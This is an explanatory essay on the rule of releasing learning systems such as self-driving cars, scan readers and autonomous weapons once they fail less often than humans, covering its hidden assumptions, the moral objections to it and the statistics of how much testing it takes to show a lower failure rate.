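# Releasing learning systems once they fail less often than the average human: the standard and its limits

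## What the standard says and what it takes for granted

Developers train a learning system by showing it many examples and adjusting its internal settings until its answers come close to the desired ones, instead of writing out its instructions line by line. Such systems read medical scans, transcribe speech and drive cars. Before one is used among people who never agreed to take part in a test, somebody has to decide that it is good enough. One common standard allows its release once it fails less often in testing than the average human does at the same task.

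The standard is appealing because people already do these tasks and sometimes fail, so a machine that fails less often seems to reduce harm from the day it takes over. It has no single known author. Versions of it appear in policy commentary, a government commission's report and company documents, usually covering one task at a time.

### The terms

A *failure* is an outcome that counts as doing the task wrong, such as a crash, a missed tumour or a wrong label on a photograph. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the *exposure*, which is the amount of activity the count covers, measured in miles, hours, cases or decisions. For example, 40 wrong readings in 1,000 scans is a failure rate of 4%.

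The unit of exposure can change how a record looks. The forum post *Humans are very reliable agents* starts from the American figure of about one traffic death per 100 million miles, assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, and arrives at one fatal decision in 10 billion. By that estimate, which the post calls rough, human drivers are about 100,000 times as reliable as a very good deep learning model. But the human figure leaves out the many bad decisions that kill nobody, while a model's error rate normally includes every wrong answer.

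A *controlled setting* is one where failures should not harm outsiders, such as a set of stored test cases, a simulator, a closed track or a supervised trial. The *human benchmark* is the human failure rate with which developers compare the machine. It need not be the average. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for developers, Ng (2018) imagines an X-ray task on which a person with only basic training errs 15% of the time, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who debate each image 2%. He takes 2% as "human level" because he wants to estimate the lowest error anyone could reach, which tells developers how much their system could still improve. That reason applies to building a system, and in a lecture, *Understanding human level performance*, Ng allows that deploying one may call for a different definition.

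A *learning system* is any system whose behaviour comes from training on data, whether or not the training continues after release. A *locked system* is a learning system whose learned behaviour changes after release only when its developers deliberately update it. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry figures appointed by the transport minister, used "learning" more narrowly, for systems that train during development, and called those that also improve themselves in operation "self-learning".

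### Why learning raises the question

Engineers don't need a human benchmark for a conventional machine because they write its code to meet requirements and then test whether it does. According to Automotive IQ's *Intelligently developing and testing the AI safety case*, writing the requirements for machine learning is almost impossible. A developer can collect thousands of pictures of crosswalks at different hours of the day but cannot describe how every crosswalk looks, including those in fog or half hidden behind a van. Without a full specification to check against, makers rely on measured performance, and they need another number to compare it with before they can call it good or bad.

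In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias gave an early account of why blame is hard to assign when a machine has no specification. People hold someone responsible only for what that person could know about and control. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who that is. It lists what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes over control from the maker. If a candle burns a house down in ordinary use, whoever lit it is at fault, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

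A neural network has no such list. Its knowledge is stored in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Its makers can only present test patterns and watch the output, without being able to inspect what the network has stored or, worse, what it has failed to store. Matthias extends his argument to machines that go on learning in use. His example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift had altered its own parameters since leaving the factory, and because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Even a mathematical proof that it will eventually approach the best possible performance would not rule out bad decisions along the way. Matthias concluded that makers in principle cannot predict what such machines will do, and that nobody can fairly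 hold them responsible for it. Society must then either give up the machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after release, since makers of a locked system at least sell the same system they tested. The argument also concerns single actions. In a footnote, Matthias grants that makers can predict behaviour statistically, for instance that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their optimal performance. He replies that such a statistic guarantees nothing about the next error and does not help to assign responsibility for it. The release rule relies on this kind of statistical prediction, so his argument does not refute it. The argument does explain why makers can offer only a failure rate, and it raises the question of who is responsible for a particular error, which a rate cannot settle.

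It is also unclear whether learning systems created the responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that bureaucracies and corporations caused harms for which no one was culpable long before machine learning, because so many people share in each decision. They argue that learning systems make this old problem worse, mainly because they are opaque and hard to predict.

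People are opaque too. Matthias remarks that examinations exist because nobody can look into another person's head, and a driving licence rests on a short test. But the examiner knows from a lifetime among people that a candidate who can handle a roundabout will almost certainly also recognise a horse. Those testing a machine have no comparable knowledge to fill the gaps in its results, so they have to rely much more on the measured failure rate.

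### The rule in use

In *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016), Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, wrote that it is sensible to allow autonomous vehicles on American roads once people judge them "safer than the average human driver". She added that there is even a case for releasing them sooner. A year later, the German commission wrote that automated driving functions may not go into use unless they are "statistically safer than human drivers".

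The two sentences look alike but differ in logic. Kalra's makes beating the average human sufficient for release, while that of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving makes it necessary and then asks how much safer the technology would have to be for society to accept it. The commission also speaks of a positive balance of risks, meaning that the system must cause less harm than human driving does. A system that fails less often than humans could still fail this test, because the test concerns total harm.

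Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has proposed a numerical version of the standard. It wants regulators to define a failure first and then set an acceptable mean time between failures, the inverse of the failure rate. As a starting point, it suggests roughly the human figure, which it puts at about 500,000 miles, or two failures per million miles. Fatal crashes are some 200 times rarer, at one death per 100 million miles, so a car could match this benchmark and still kill more often than human drivers do.

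Most of Mobileye's proposal is about how to define failure, and it treats errors of perception separately from errors of judgement. If the system misses a car in the road ahead, any two observers would agree that it has failed. Decisions have no such ground truth, because they depend on how much risk society accepts in exchange for movement. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest policy is to crawl, in case a child on an electric bike shoots out, but no human drives like that because it would block the street. A speed limit only partly specifies how much risk is acceptable. Until a regulator specifies the rest, nobody can count failures of judgement, whether by machines or people.

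Mobileye's engineering follows the same division. For perception, it aims for the longest possible time between failures and builds two separate subsystems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). If each misses one dangerous object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same object once in a million, so the company can test each subsystem against a far easier target. That figure no longer holds if fog blinds both at once. For decisions, the company aims for no failures at all. It uses a formal model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which assumes the worst case within set limits and prescribes safe distances, with the guarantee that the car will never *cause* an accident. Mobileye has thus gone back to a specification for decisions and relies on measured failure rates only for perception, for which it cannot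 write one.

Comparing systems with people became routine in image recognition, partly because of an estimate of the human error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Jeff Dean of Google argued, in remarks reported by SiliconANGLE, that if vision systems can tell dogs from cats as accurately as humans, they should be useful in identifying a range of medical problems. SiliconANGLE also reported that a system trained on 150,000 eye images exceeded human accuracy in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It is less clear whether such a result should decide release. In a letter entitled *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, Andrew Ng wrote that outperforming humans is a milestone that earns a research paper, but that he had not always found the goal as useful when building production systems.

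### Four assumptions

Suppose a program that reads scans for tumours errs on 4% of test cases, and doctors err on 5% of the same cases. Under the standard, the program is ready for hospitals, but that conclusion follows only if four further things are true.

The program's 4% error rate has to hold in use. Suppose that the program errs on 3% of sharp scans and 13% of blurred ones, while doctors err on 4.5% and 9.5%. If one test scan in ten is blurred, the program errs on 4% of cases overall and the doctors on 5%. At a hospital with older equipment, where four scans in ten are blurred, the program errs on 7% and the doctors on 6.5%. The doctors now do better, although neither they nor the program has changed. Engineers call such a difference between test cases and real ones *distribution shift*. Google Research's *Lessons Learned from Developing ML for Healthcare* (2019) describes it as a pronounced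 problem in medicine, where randomly splitting one dataset into training and test cases, a common practice elsewhere, is not enough. Medical researchers prefer several independent test sets from different patient populations. The problem often starts with how developers get their data. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist cited in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, observes that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business, collected without considering where the system will be used. He recommends that developers gather data across the full range of conditions the system will meet. Even that would not cover cases that are new to everyone.

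The two percentages also have to count the same thing. In many machine learning problems, as Ng notes in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, the answers used to count errors come from a person looking at the same sort of input as the machine. If a panel of doctors labelled the test scans, a doctor who spots a tumour the panel overlooked is marked wrong, and a program trained on the same panel's labels is marked right for overlooking it too. This is a serious concern in a field where, according to the SiliconANGLE report, two certified eye specialists agreed on the same images only about 60% of the time. Google Research points out that a biopsy would give an independent check.

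Error totals can also hide differences in the kinds of error made. In 1,000 scans, the program might make 40 errors and the doctors 50, but the program's errors might include 20 missed tumours and the doctors' only 10. Matthias describes a lung-cancer program whose designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, a choice that a single error rate cannot show.

The standard also assumes that a rate below the average is reason enough for release. If the average is 5%, half the doctors might err on 2% of cases and half on 8%. A program that errs on 4% would help the second group's patients and harm the first's. It would also do worse than a team like Ng's, which errs on 2%, in any hospital where such a team already discusses every image. A lower rate can also come with more failures. Doctors who read 10,000 scans a year at 5% make 500 mistakes. If cheap automated reading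 leads the hospital to order 15,000, the program makes 600 at 4%. Some of the extra scans will catch disease that would otherwise have been missed, so the change may still do more good than harm, but the two rates can't show whether it does. They also don't determine who is accountable to the patients affected by those 600 mistakes.

Last, the error rate has to stay low. The 4% applies to one version of the program in one period. An update produces a different program, and a program that keeps learning in use drifts away from the version that passed the test, with each copy changing differently. Even a locked program's error rate can change, because the hospital may buy a new scanner or begin to serve an older population. The doctors' 5% can change too. Doctors may improve with better equipment, or they may get worse. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving worried that people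 lose skills, in surgery as well as driving, once machines take over the tasks that keep them in practice. If doctors get worse, a program could stay ahead of the average human for years without improving.

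## The moral and policy arguments

The main moral argument for releasing a machine that beats the human average is about expected harm. Applied to driving, it has four premises:

- People drive now, and their mistakes kill.
- Automated cars would take over trips that people would otherwise drive.
- The cars would cause fewer deaths on those trips.
- What matters is the total number of deaths, whoever dies and however it happens.

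If all four are true, each day of delay leads to avoidable deaths. Mark Rosekind argued this way in 2016, when he headed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), he told a symposium that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more might die while everyone waited for a perfect car.

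Delaying the release of safer self-driving cars by one day would cause few extra deaths at first. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, or about 100 a day. Self-driving cars with a 10% lower death rate would save about ten people a day if they drove every mile, but one person every ten days if they drove one mile in a hundred. The number of deaths caused by a delay therefore depends mostly on how quickly the cars spread and improve after release, which takes decades.

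### RAND's model of early release

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate the harm from delaying automated cars. They compared allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a simple model that predicts very little by itself. The user supplies assumptions about the growth in driving, the future safety of ordinary cars, how quickly automated cars spread, how safe they are at the start and later, how they affect the amount people travel, and whether owners can upgrade cars they have already bought. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars.

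Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of them. Over 30 years it did so in every scenario, in many cases by more than half a million lives.

RAND published two of the scenarios in detail. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on near perfection, so sales start in 2040. Buyers are less wary of these cars, which reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

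The 20-year delay thus results in 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. Very little of that difference can come from cars that are only 10% safer. In the early-release scenario, the cars are nearly perfect after 15 years on sale, long before they make up most of the traffic. Most of the lives are saved in later decades, when nearly perfect cars are much more common than they would have been after a late start.

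The result depends on the assumption that cars improve quickly only if many people use them. Kalra and Groves reason that learning systems improve by driving on varied roads and in varied weather, and that small test fleets with safety drivers gather this experience slowly. RAND acknowledges that deaths under the strict and permissive policies might be comparable if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, but calls this implausible.

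Later evidence, if accurate, suggests that a company can greatly improve its cars without selling them to consumers across the country. *Ten Times Safer* (2026), an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, cites figures from the robotaxi company Waymo, which reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks over more than 220 million driverless miles. Americans collectively drive that far in less than an hour. But Waymo's cars covered those miles on public roads, so its record supports a limited release more than it supports keeping the cars in testing.

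### Releasing a machine that is worse than people

Writing for RAND in 2016, Kalra mentioned the argument that releasing cars while they are still *less* safe than the average driver might help developers improve them faster. This argument also depends on the assumption about learning.

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and automated cars doing all the driving there would kill 120. If regulators release the cars immediately, the cars learn from traffic and after two years kill only 50 people a year. If regulators keep them in testing, the cars take seven years to reach that level. Over ten years, 640 people die with immediate release and 850 with waiting. But if two years of testing would have improved the cars just as much, only 600 people die with waiting, and immediate release causes 40 more deaths without any benefit. The case for releasing a worse-than-human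 machine therefore depends on whether its release provides learning that developers can't get in any other way.

Early release also exposes people on the road today to more danger for the sake of people on the road later. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, treat this as a transfer of risk in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They ask how far regulators should discount a future benefit that may never arrive. In the example, the 40 extra deaths come first, and the improvement that would justify them is a forecast. They point to the pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in 2018, well before a fatality would have been expected at human death rates.

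Kalra and Groves did not recommend release at the bare average. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that one crash by a car that wasn't ready could anger the public enough to stop the industry. Their report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), concluded that requiring a car to be just better than average may be too permissive, given what society expects of machines, and that "a middle ground" may save the most lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

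Others doubted that the cars would be safer. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Harvey Rosenfield of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, who called the promised fall in deaths "simply speculation" and expected new dangers while automated and ordinary cars share the road. RAND's model cannot be used to test his objection, because the user enters the safety of the cars as an assumption.

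### Safer than which driver?

Crashes can rise even if a self-driving car really beats the average driver. Suppose 100 drivers each cover a million miles. Ninety are careful and have one crash each, while ten are reckless and have 11 each, for a total of 200 crashes and a mean of 2 per million miles. A self-driving car that has 1.5 crashes per million miles beats that mean but crashes more often than the 90 careful drivers, so crashes would rise if only they switched to it.

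| Who switches to the machine | Crashes by people | Crashes by the machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Everyone | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Only the 90 careful drivers | 110 | 135 | 245 |
| Only the 10 reckless drivers | 90 | 15 | 105 |

Each reckless driver who switches prevents 9.5 crashes, and each careful driver who switches adds half a crash. Total crashes therefore fall as long as more than one in 20 of those who switch is reckless. If people switch at random, about one in ten will be reckless, which is twice the share needed. But if the cars appeal mostly to cautious people, or if reckless drivers enjoy driving too much to give it up, the share could drop below one in 20 and crashes could rise.

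Drivers also vary widely in how safely they drive. In a slide presentation, Koopman (2024) attributes 28% of American road deaths to driving under the influence and 26% to speeding, and rates a 60-year-old driver about 3.5 times as good as a 16-year-old. The average includes all of these people, so a car that only matches it is more dangerous than a typical sober adult. Regulators could leave drunk drivers out of the benchmark, as Koopman and Widen mention, but the benchmark would then be harder to beat and would no longer describe the drivers actually on the road.

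The risk of driving depends on the road as well as the driver. According to Koopman and Widen, the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. A car that works only on good roads in fair weather could therefore have fewer deaths per mile than the statewide average while driving worse than people do in the same conditions.

Differences between vehicles can also distort the comparison. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, where the entire improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. These cars are more dangerous when the computer drives than when a person does. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, because the benefit of the brakes makes up for the harm the computer adds. They cite an analysis by the transport researcher Noah Goodall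 in which early adopters of a partial automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, even though the cars still did much better than the national fleet.

The premise that the machine replaces a human driver should specify which driver, on which road and in which car. If automatic emergency brakes could be installed in cars that people drive, comparing the automated car with today's average vehicle attributes the brakes' safety benefit to the computer driver.

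### Fewer deaths but different victims

The premise that only the total matters is a moral claim, so better crash data cannot prove it. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but Goodall thinks it may still be unacceptable.

Consent is one reason, since pedestrians, unlike passengers, haven't chosen to use an automated car. Kalra wrote in a 2016 commentary for RAND that giving buyers safety information lets them decide whether to use such a car, but that this may be little comfort to people who want nothing to do with the cars and still have to share the road with them.

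But pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, so a lack of consent cannot by itself rule out the machine. The complaint is much stronger when the machine increases their risk. Most people both ride and walk, so a person might face more danger on foot and still be safer overall. That would not hold for everyone in a case Koopman describes in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, where affluent people ride in robotaxis that never kill their passengers, while poorer people who cannot afford the ride are three times as likely as now to die on foot. Three times the 7,522 pedestrian deaths of 2022 is a little over half of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, so total deaths would fall significantly, but the people made safer would not be the ones put at greater risk.

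It is hard to tell whether anything like this is already happening. In another set of slides, Koopman (2024) notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents (15%) recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department took place in the Tenderloin, a poor district. To tell whether residents there face a higher risk than people elsewhere, we would also need to know how much of the robotaxis' driving took place in the district.

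### What Koopman would add

Koopman and Widen accept the German commission's positive balance of risks as "a necessary but insufficient condition". They want the comparison to use similar vehicles and driving conditions, and they add five further criteria.

Koopman and Widen would limit *risk transfer*, so that no vulnerable or disadvantaged group faces more danger. An expert report for the European Commission in 2020 had gone further, recommending that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if total harm falls. Koopman and Widen also apply the idea to single emergencies. They suggest that once some harm is likely, the car should not steer into anyone who would otherwise have been safe. For example, it should not swerve away from a tree and run over a pedestrian, even if hitting the tree would badly injure several passengers. They admit that this rule may not minimise total harm,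 but they consider it defensible until people agree on a better one.

Their next criterion is that *negligent driving* should be vanishingly rare. If an automated car runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk, the manufacturer should not escape responsibility because the fleet has saved other people. Courts don't excuse human drivers that way, and Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". To address the question of responsibility that Matthias raised, they propose treating the computer as a driver under ordinary negligence law and holding the manufacturer responsible.

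Koopman and Widen also want developers to count all crashes, as well as those for which the machine is at fault, and to show an improvement on both measures. They imagine robotaxis that brake so unexpectedly that human drivers rear-end them twice as often as they rear-end other cars. The law might blame the human every time, but the robotaxis would still be causing more crashes.

*Conformance to safety standards* differs from the other requirements because it provides evidence about safety rather than directly making the outcome fairer or more lawful. Under the main standards, developers identify hazards, reduce them, and plan for a single fault that could affect many cars at once. This evidence is useful while deaths are still too rare to count, which Koopman and Widen expect to be the case for the first several years. Companies often object that standards stifle innovation, but Koopman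 and Widen answer that these standards leave the choice of technology open.

Koopman and Widen also want regulators to address *concentrated risk*, where many failures follow the same pattern. In American recalls, the regulator already identifies a specific dangerous behaviour, such as failing to stop fully at stop signs, and requires a fix, whatever the car's overall crash rate. The British principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" similarly raises the question of whether the maker could reasonably have reduced each hazard further.

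Koopman gives an extreme example in which automated cars replace every human driver and annual American road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000. However, all 10,000 victims are children in school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. He expects the public to reject such a system despite the 30,000 lives it saves.

This is very plausible as a prediction about public opinion but less conclusive as a moral argument, because the 30,000 people who would otherwise have died matter too. The example is persuasive largely because it seems that the engineers could fix such an obvious flaw. If they could fix it in a week, releasing the cars first would be indefensible. If they could never fix it, banning the cars would lead to 30,000 more deaths every year, and Koopman would need a stronger reason than the public's likely reaction. He says he would start with a system that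 meets the other requirements, even if it might save somewhat fewer lives, and then reduce total harm further.

The remaining criterion, *ethics and equity*, covers testing unfinished cars in poor neighbourhoods, where injured residents are likely to receive less compensation. It also covers companies keeping crash details secret, or blaming a test driver for failures that their own test programme made likely. Koopman has since added the effect on transport as a whole. If cheap robotaxis draw people away from safer buses and trains, or lead them to travel more, road deaths per person could rise even while deaths per mile fall.

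Koopman treats each of these as a separate constraint, so a car that fails one is unacceptable however well it does on the others. A weighted score would instead let a company make up for endangering pedestrians by protecting passengers very well. Koopman borrows his approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing", which means looking for an option that is good enough in every required respect instead of one that scores best on a single measure.

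### The cost of a higher bar

Supporters of the expected-harm argument will reply that each added requirement can delay release. On average across RAND's two scenarios, delaying the whole rollout by a month would lead to about 2,000 more deaths, most of them decades later. Koopman answers that he isn't asking for perfection. Most of his thresholds refer to what a competent human driver does, and once a car meets them all, he sees no reason to wait for further improvement. But his thresholds could still lead to deaths through delay, since a car could save thousands of lives and still fail one of them.

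The harm from delay depends on what regulators hold back. In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in crashes, proposed a staged approach. As Changing Lanes describes it, automated cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse in any operating environment, before full commercial deployment. Supervised pilot projects could start much earlier, with suggested thresholds of two and four times human safety. The cars would keep learning from real traffic, which was RAND's main reason for favouring early release.

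The tenfold requirement would still keep cars that are four times safer than people out of full commercial use, and some people would die as a result. Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the proposal and endorses it, argues that the requirement is realistic because Waymo already meets it. Waymo does meet it for serious-injury crashes, where a 94% reduction is more than tenfold. But the proposal also applies to all injury crashes, and even Waymo, the leading company, would fall short there. It reports an 82% reduction in those crashes, which makes its cars between five and six times safer.

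The rule against being worse in any single environment is also hard to enforce, because deaths in a small district or in unusual weather are so rare that it is difficult to tell whether they are due to an unsafe car or to chance. Changing Lanes suggests judging each environment by injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations, which are common enough to count.

### The same argument about weapons

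Supporters of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, make a similar argument. Their benchmark is how well human soldiers obey international humanitarian law, which requires them to distinguish combatants from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposes in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020) that militaries accept autonomous weapons only if they limit civilian casualties better than soldiers do. He is convinced that robots will eventually behave better than people, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. He argues that a robot need not shoot first to save itself, and that designers can leave out the anger and frustration that lead soldiers to commit atrocities. Robots may also have better sensors and combine information faster. He wants them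 to fight alongside soldiers and report any violations they observe.

His version is stricter about release than RAND's. He wants a moratorium until the weapons have demonstrated a humanitarian benefit, and a ban if they prove unable to reduce civilian harm. He does not suggest using them early so that they can learn from mistakes in combat.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, defended comparing autonomous weapons with human soldiers in his 2023 paper *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that critics compare the weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. He cites a study of experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs who went through simulated combat without enough sleep and in extreme weather. Their mental performance declined more than it would have from alcohol intoxication. In another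 study, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Anxious officers got almost 20% of the decisions wrong, about twice as many as calm officers did.

Better training does not seem to solve the problem. Heller describes a test in which air-defence officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft, and experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. He also doubts that putting a person in charge of the machine would help much, because people tend to trust automated recommendations too readily. He would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", so that people would exercise their judgement when deciding whether to approve the weapon rather than at the moment of attack.

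This is good evidence that the human benchmark is low, but it doesn't include a failure rate for the machine. Heller predicts that autonomous weapons will come to obey the law better than soldiers because sensors and software are improving. The studies he cites also used simulations and shooting tests, where researchers knew who was a threat. In war, it may take months to establish whether someone who was killed was a combatant, and it may never be established.

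Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reject the comparison with humans on moral grounds. They argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone, and that the laws of war were made for people, with all their faults. It therefore "makes no sense" to judge humans and machines by the same standard of effectiveness. No reduction in the failure rate would answer this objection. Heller considers this its basic weakness, because the objection would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians.

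Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic also make a practical argument, which someone who cares only about casualties could accept. They say that Heller compares real soldiers with an imagined machine, when he should look at the systems that militaries are building. Developers often test these on limited, artificial or unsuitable data, and militaries value them for speed and volume. Schwarz and Renic cite a targeting process in which a person approves as many as 80 targets an hour. At that volume, a system with a lower error rate could still make more errors in total, as with cheap automated scan reading.

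Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers die and perhaps fewer civilians too. He adds that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. An autonomous weapon could then pass or fail Arkin's test depending on whether officials count civilian deaths per attack, over a whole war, or over all the wars a country chooses to fight.

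## How much testing can show a lower failure rate

Even if regulators agreed on which failures to count and which drivers to compare a car with, its developers would still have to show that it fails less often than those drivers. A test is only a sample of the car's driving, so a dangerous car can get through a short test by luck and a safe one can crash on its first day. The length of test needed depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

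### Testing without a single failure

The simplest case is a machine that never fails during its test. Suppose that it has the same small chance *r* of failing in every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of driving *n* miles without failing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly exp(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a machine has driven *n* miles without failing, either its failure rate is below 3/*n* or it has had luck that comes at most one time in 20. Statisticians say that such a test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

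American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To bring 3/*n* down to that figure, a car has to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone.

The 95% means that a car no better than human drivers would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the car is safer than people. Safer cars would often fail too. A car twice as safe as the human average would kill somebody in 78% of such tests, and a car ten times as safe would do so in 26%.

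### How far the cars would have to drive

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report that also covers the case where cars fail during testing. The report converts miles into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the developer wants to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
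|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the cars never fail | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

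Measuring a rate takes much more driving than putting an upper limit on it, because random counts vary by about their square root. A fleet expected to have 100 failures over some distance will typically have about ten more or fewer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the rate to within 20% requires 96 failures. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths.

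Showing a 20% improvement takes billions of miles for the same reason. In one billion miles, human drivers would kill about 10.9 people, and a car that is 20% safer would kill 8.7. That is a difference of about two deaths, but chance typically moves the car's count by three. In 5 billion miles, the difference grows to 11 deaths, while chance typically moves the count by between six and seven. A car that is 20% safer would then show a statistically significant improvement in half of all tests. Raising that to four in five takes 11 billion miles.

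The distance grows very quickly as the improvement gets smaller. A car that is only 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles, which would take the fleet nearly 10,000 years. A car that kills half as many people as human drivers would need only one to two billion miles.

Even these figures are best cases, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles. Over a test lasting decades, the benchmark could move by more than the 20% difference the test is meant to detect. The test would be shorter if regulators accepted a car that might be slightly worse than people. If a car is truly 20% safer, it takes about 2.8 billion miles to rule out that it is more than 20% worse.

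### Frequent failures are much easier

A program that misreads 4% of scans when doctors misread 5% also fails 20% less often. By the same formula, about 2,500 scans are enough to show it. Both tests require about 100 failures, but the program makes an error once every 25 scans, while the car kills someone once every 115 million miles. If researchers also have to measure the doctors' error rate, the program and the doctors each need to read between 5,000 and 6,000 scans, which is still feasible.

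Rare but serious mistakes are as hard to count in medicine as on the road. If doctors miss a certain fast-growing tumour once in 10,000 scans, the program would have to read 30,000 scans without missing a single such tumour to show that it does no worse.

Developers of driverless cars could also count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Peter Bishop (2016), of the firm Adelard, suggested this in a mailing-list reply to Kalra and Paddock's report. He argued that crashes might matter more than deaths, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that prevent deaths in many crashes. From a graph in the report, he estimated that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

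His figure assumes a million miles without any crash, but Google's test fleet had already had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, most of them minor. As with Mobileye's benchmark, a car could have few crashes and still kill more often than human drivers do, for instance if it occasionally fails to see a pedestrian and doesn't brake at all.

### What breaks the calculation

The 3/*n* bound assumes that failures are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons to doubt this. A sudden change in driving conditions can make a car err several times in a row, and a first error can corrupt the software's internal state and lead to more. Suppose failures always come in bursts of ten, but the average failure rate stays the same. Bursts are then a tenth as frequent as independent failures would be, so a car that fails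 as often as people do has a 74% chance of completing the test distance without a failure, instead of 5%. Its developer would have to drive ten times as far to reach the same confidence.

Salako and Zhao also found that a perfect record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A likely reason is that a system with a perfect record may be one that fails in long streaks but hasn't started one yet, while a few isolated failures suggest that the system doesn't fail in long streaks.

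The test conditions must also match the conditions of use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn against predicting winter safety from summer driving and note that a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will operate.

Updates are a more basic problem because each one produces a different program and so, strictly speaking, restarts the count. A company that updates its cars every 20 million miles will never collect 275 million on any one version. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues mention one argument for treating the failure rate as constant across updates. Many cars have a simple safety subsystem that can bring them to a stop, and it may prevent so many accidents that changes to the learned software make little difference.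 They accept this only as a first approximation, because new driving software also changes which dangers the subsystem has to handle.

### Starting from prior evidence

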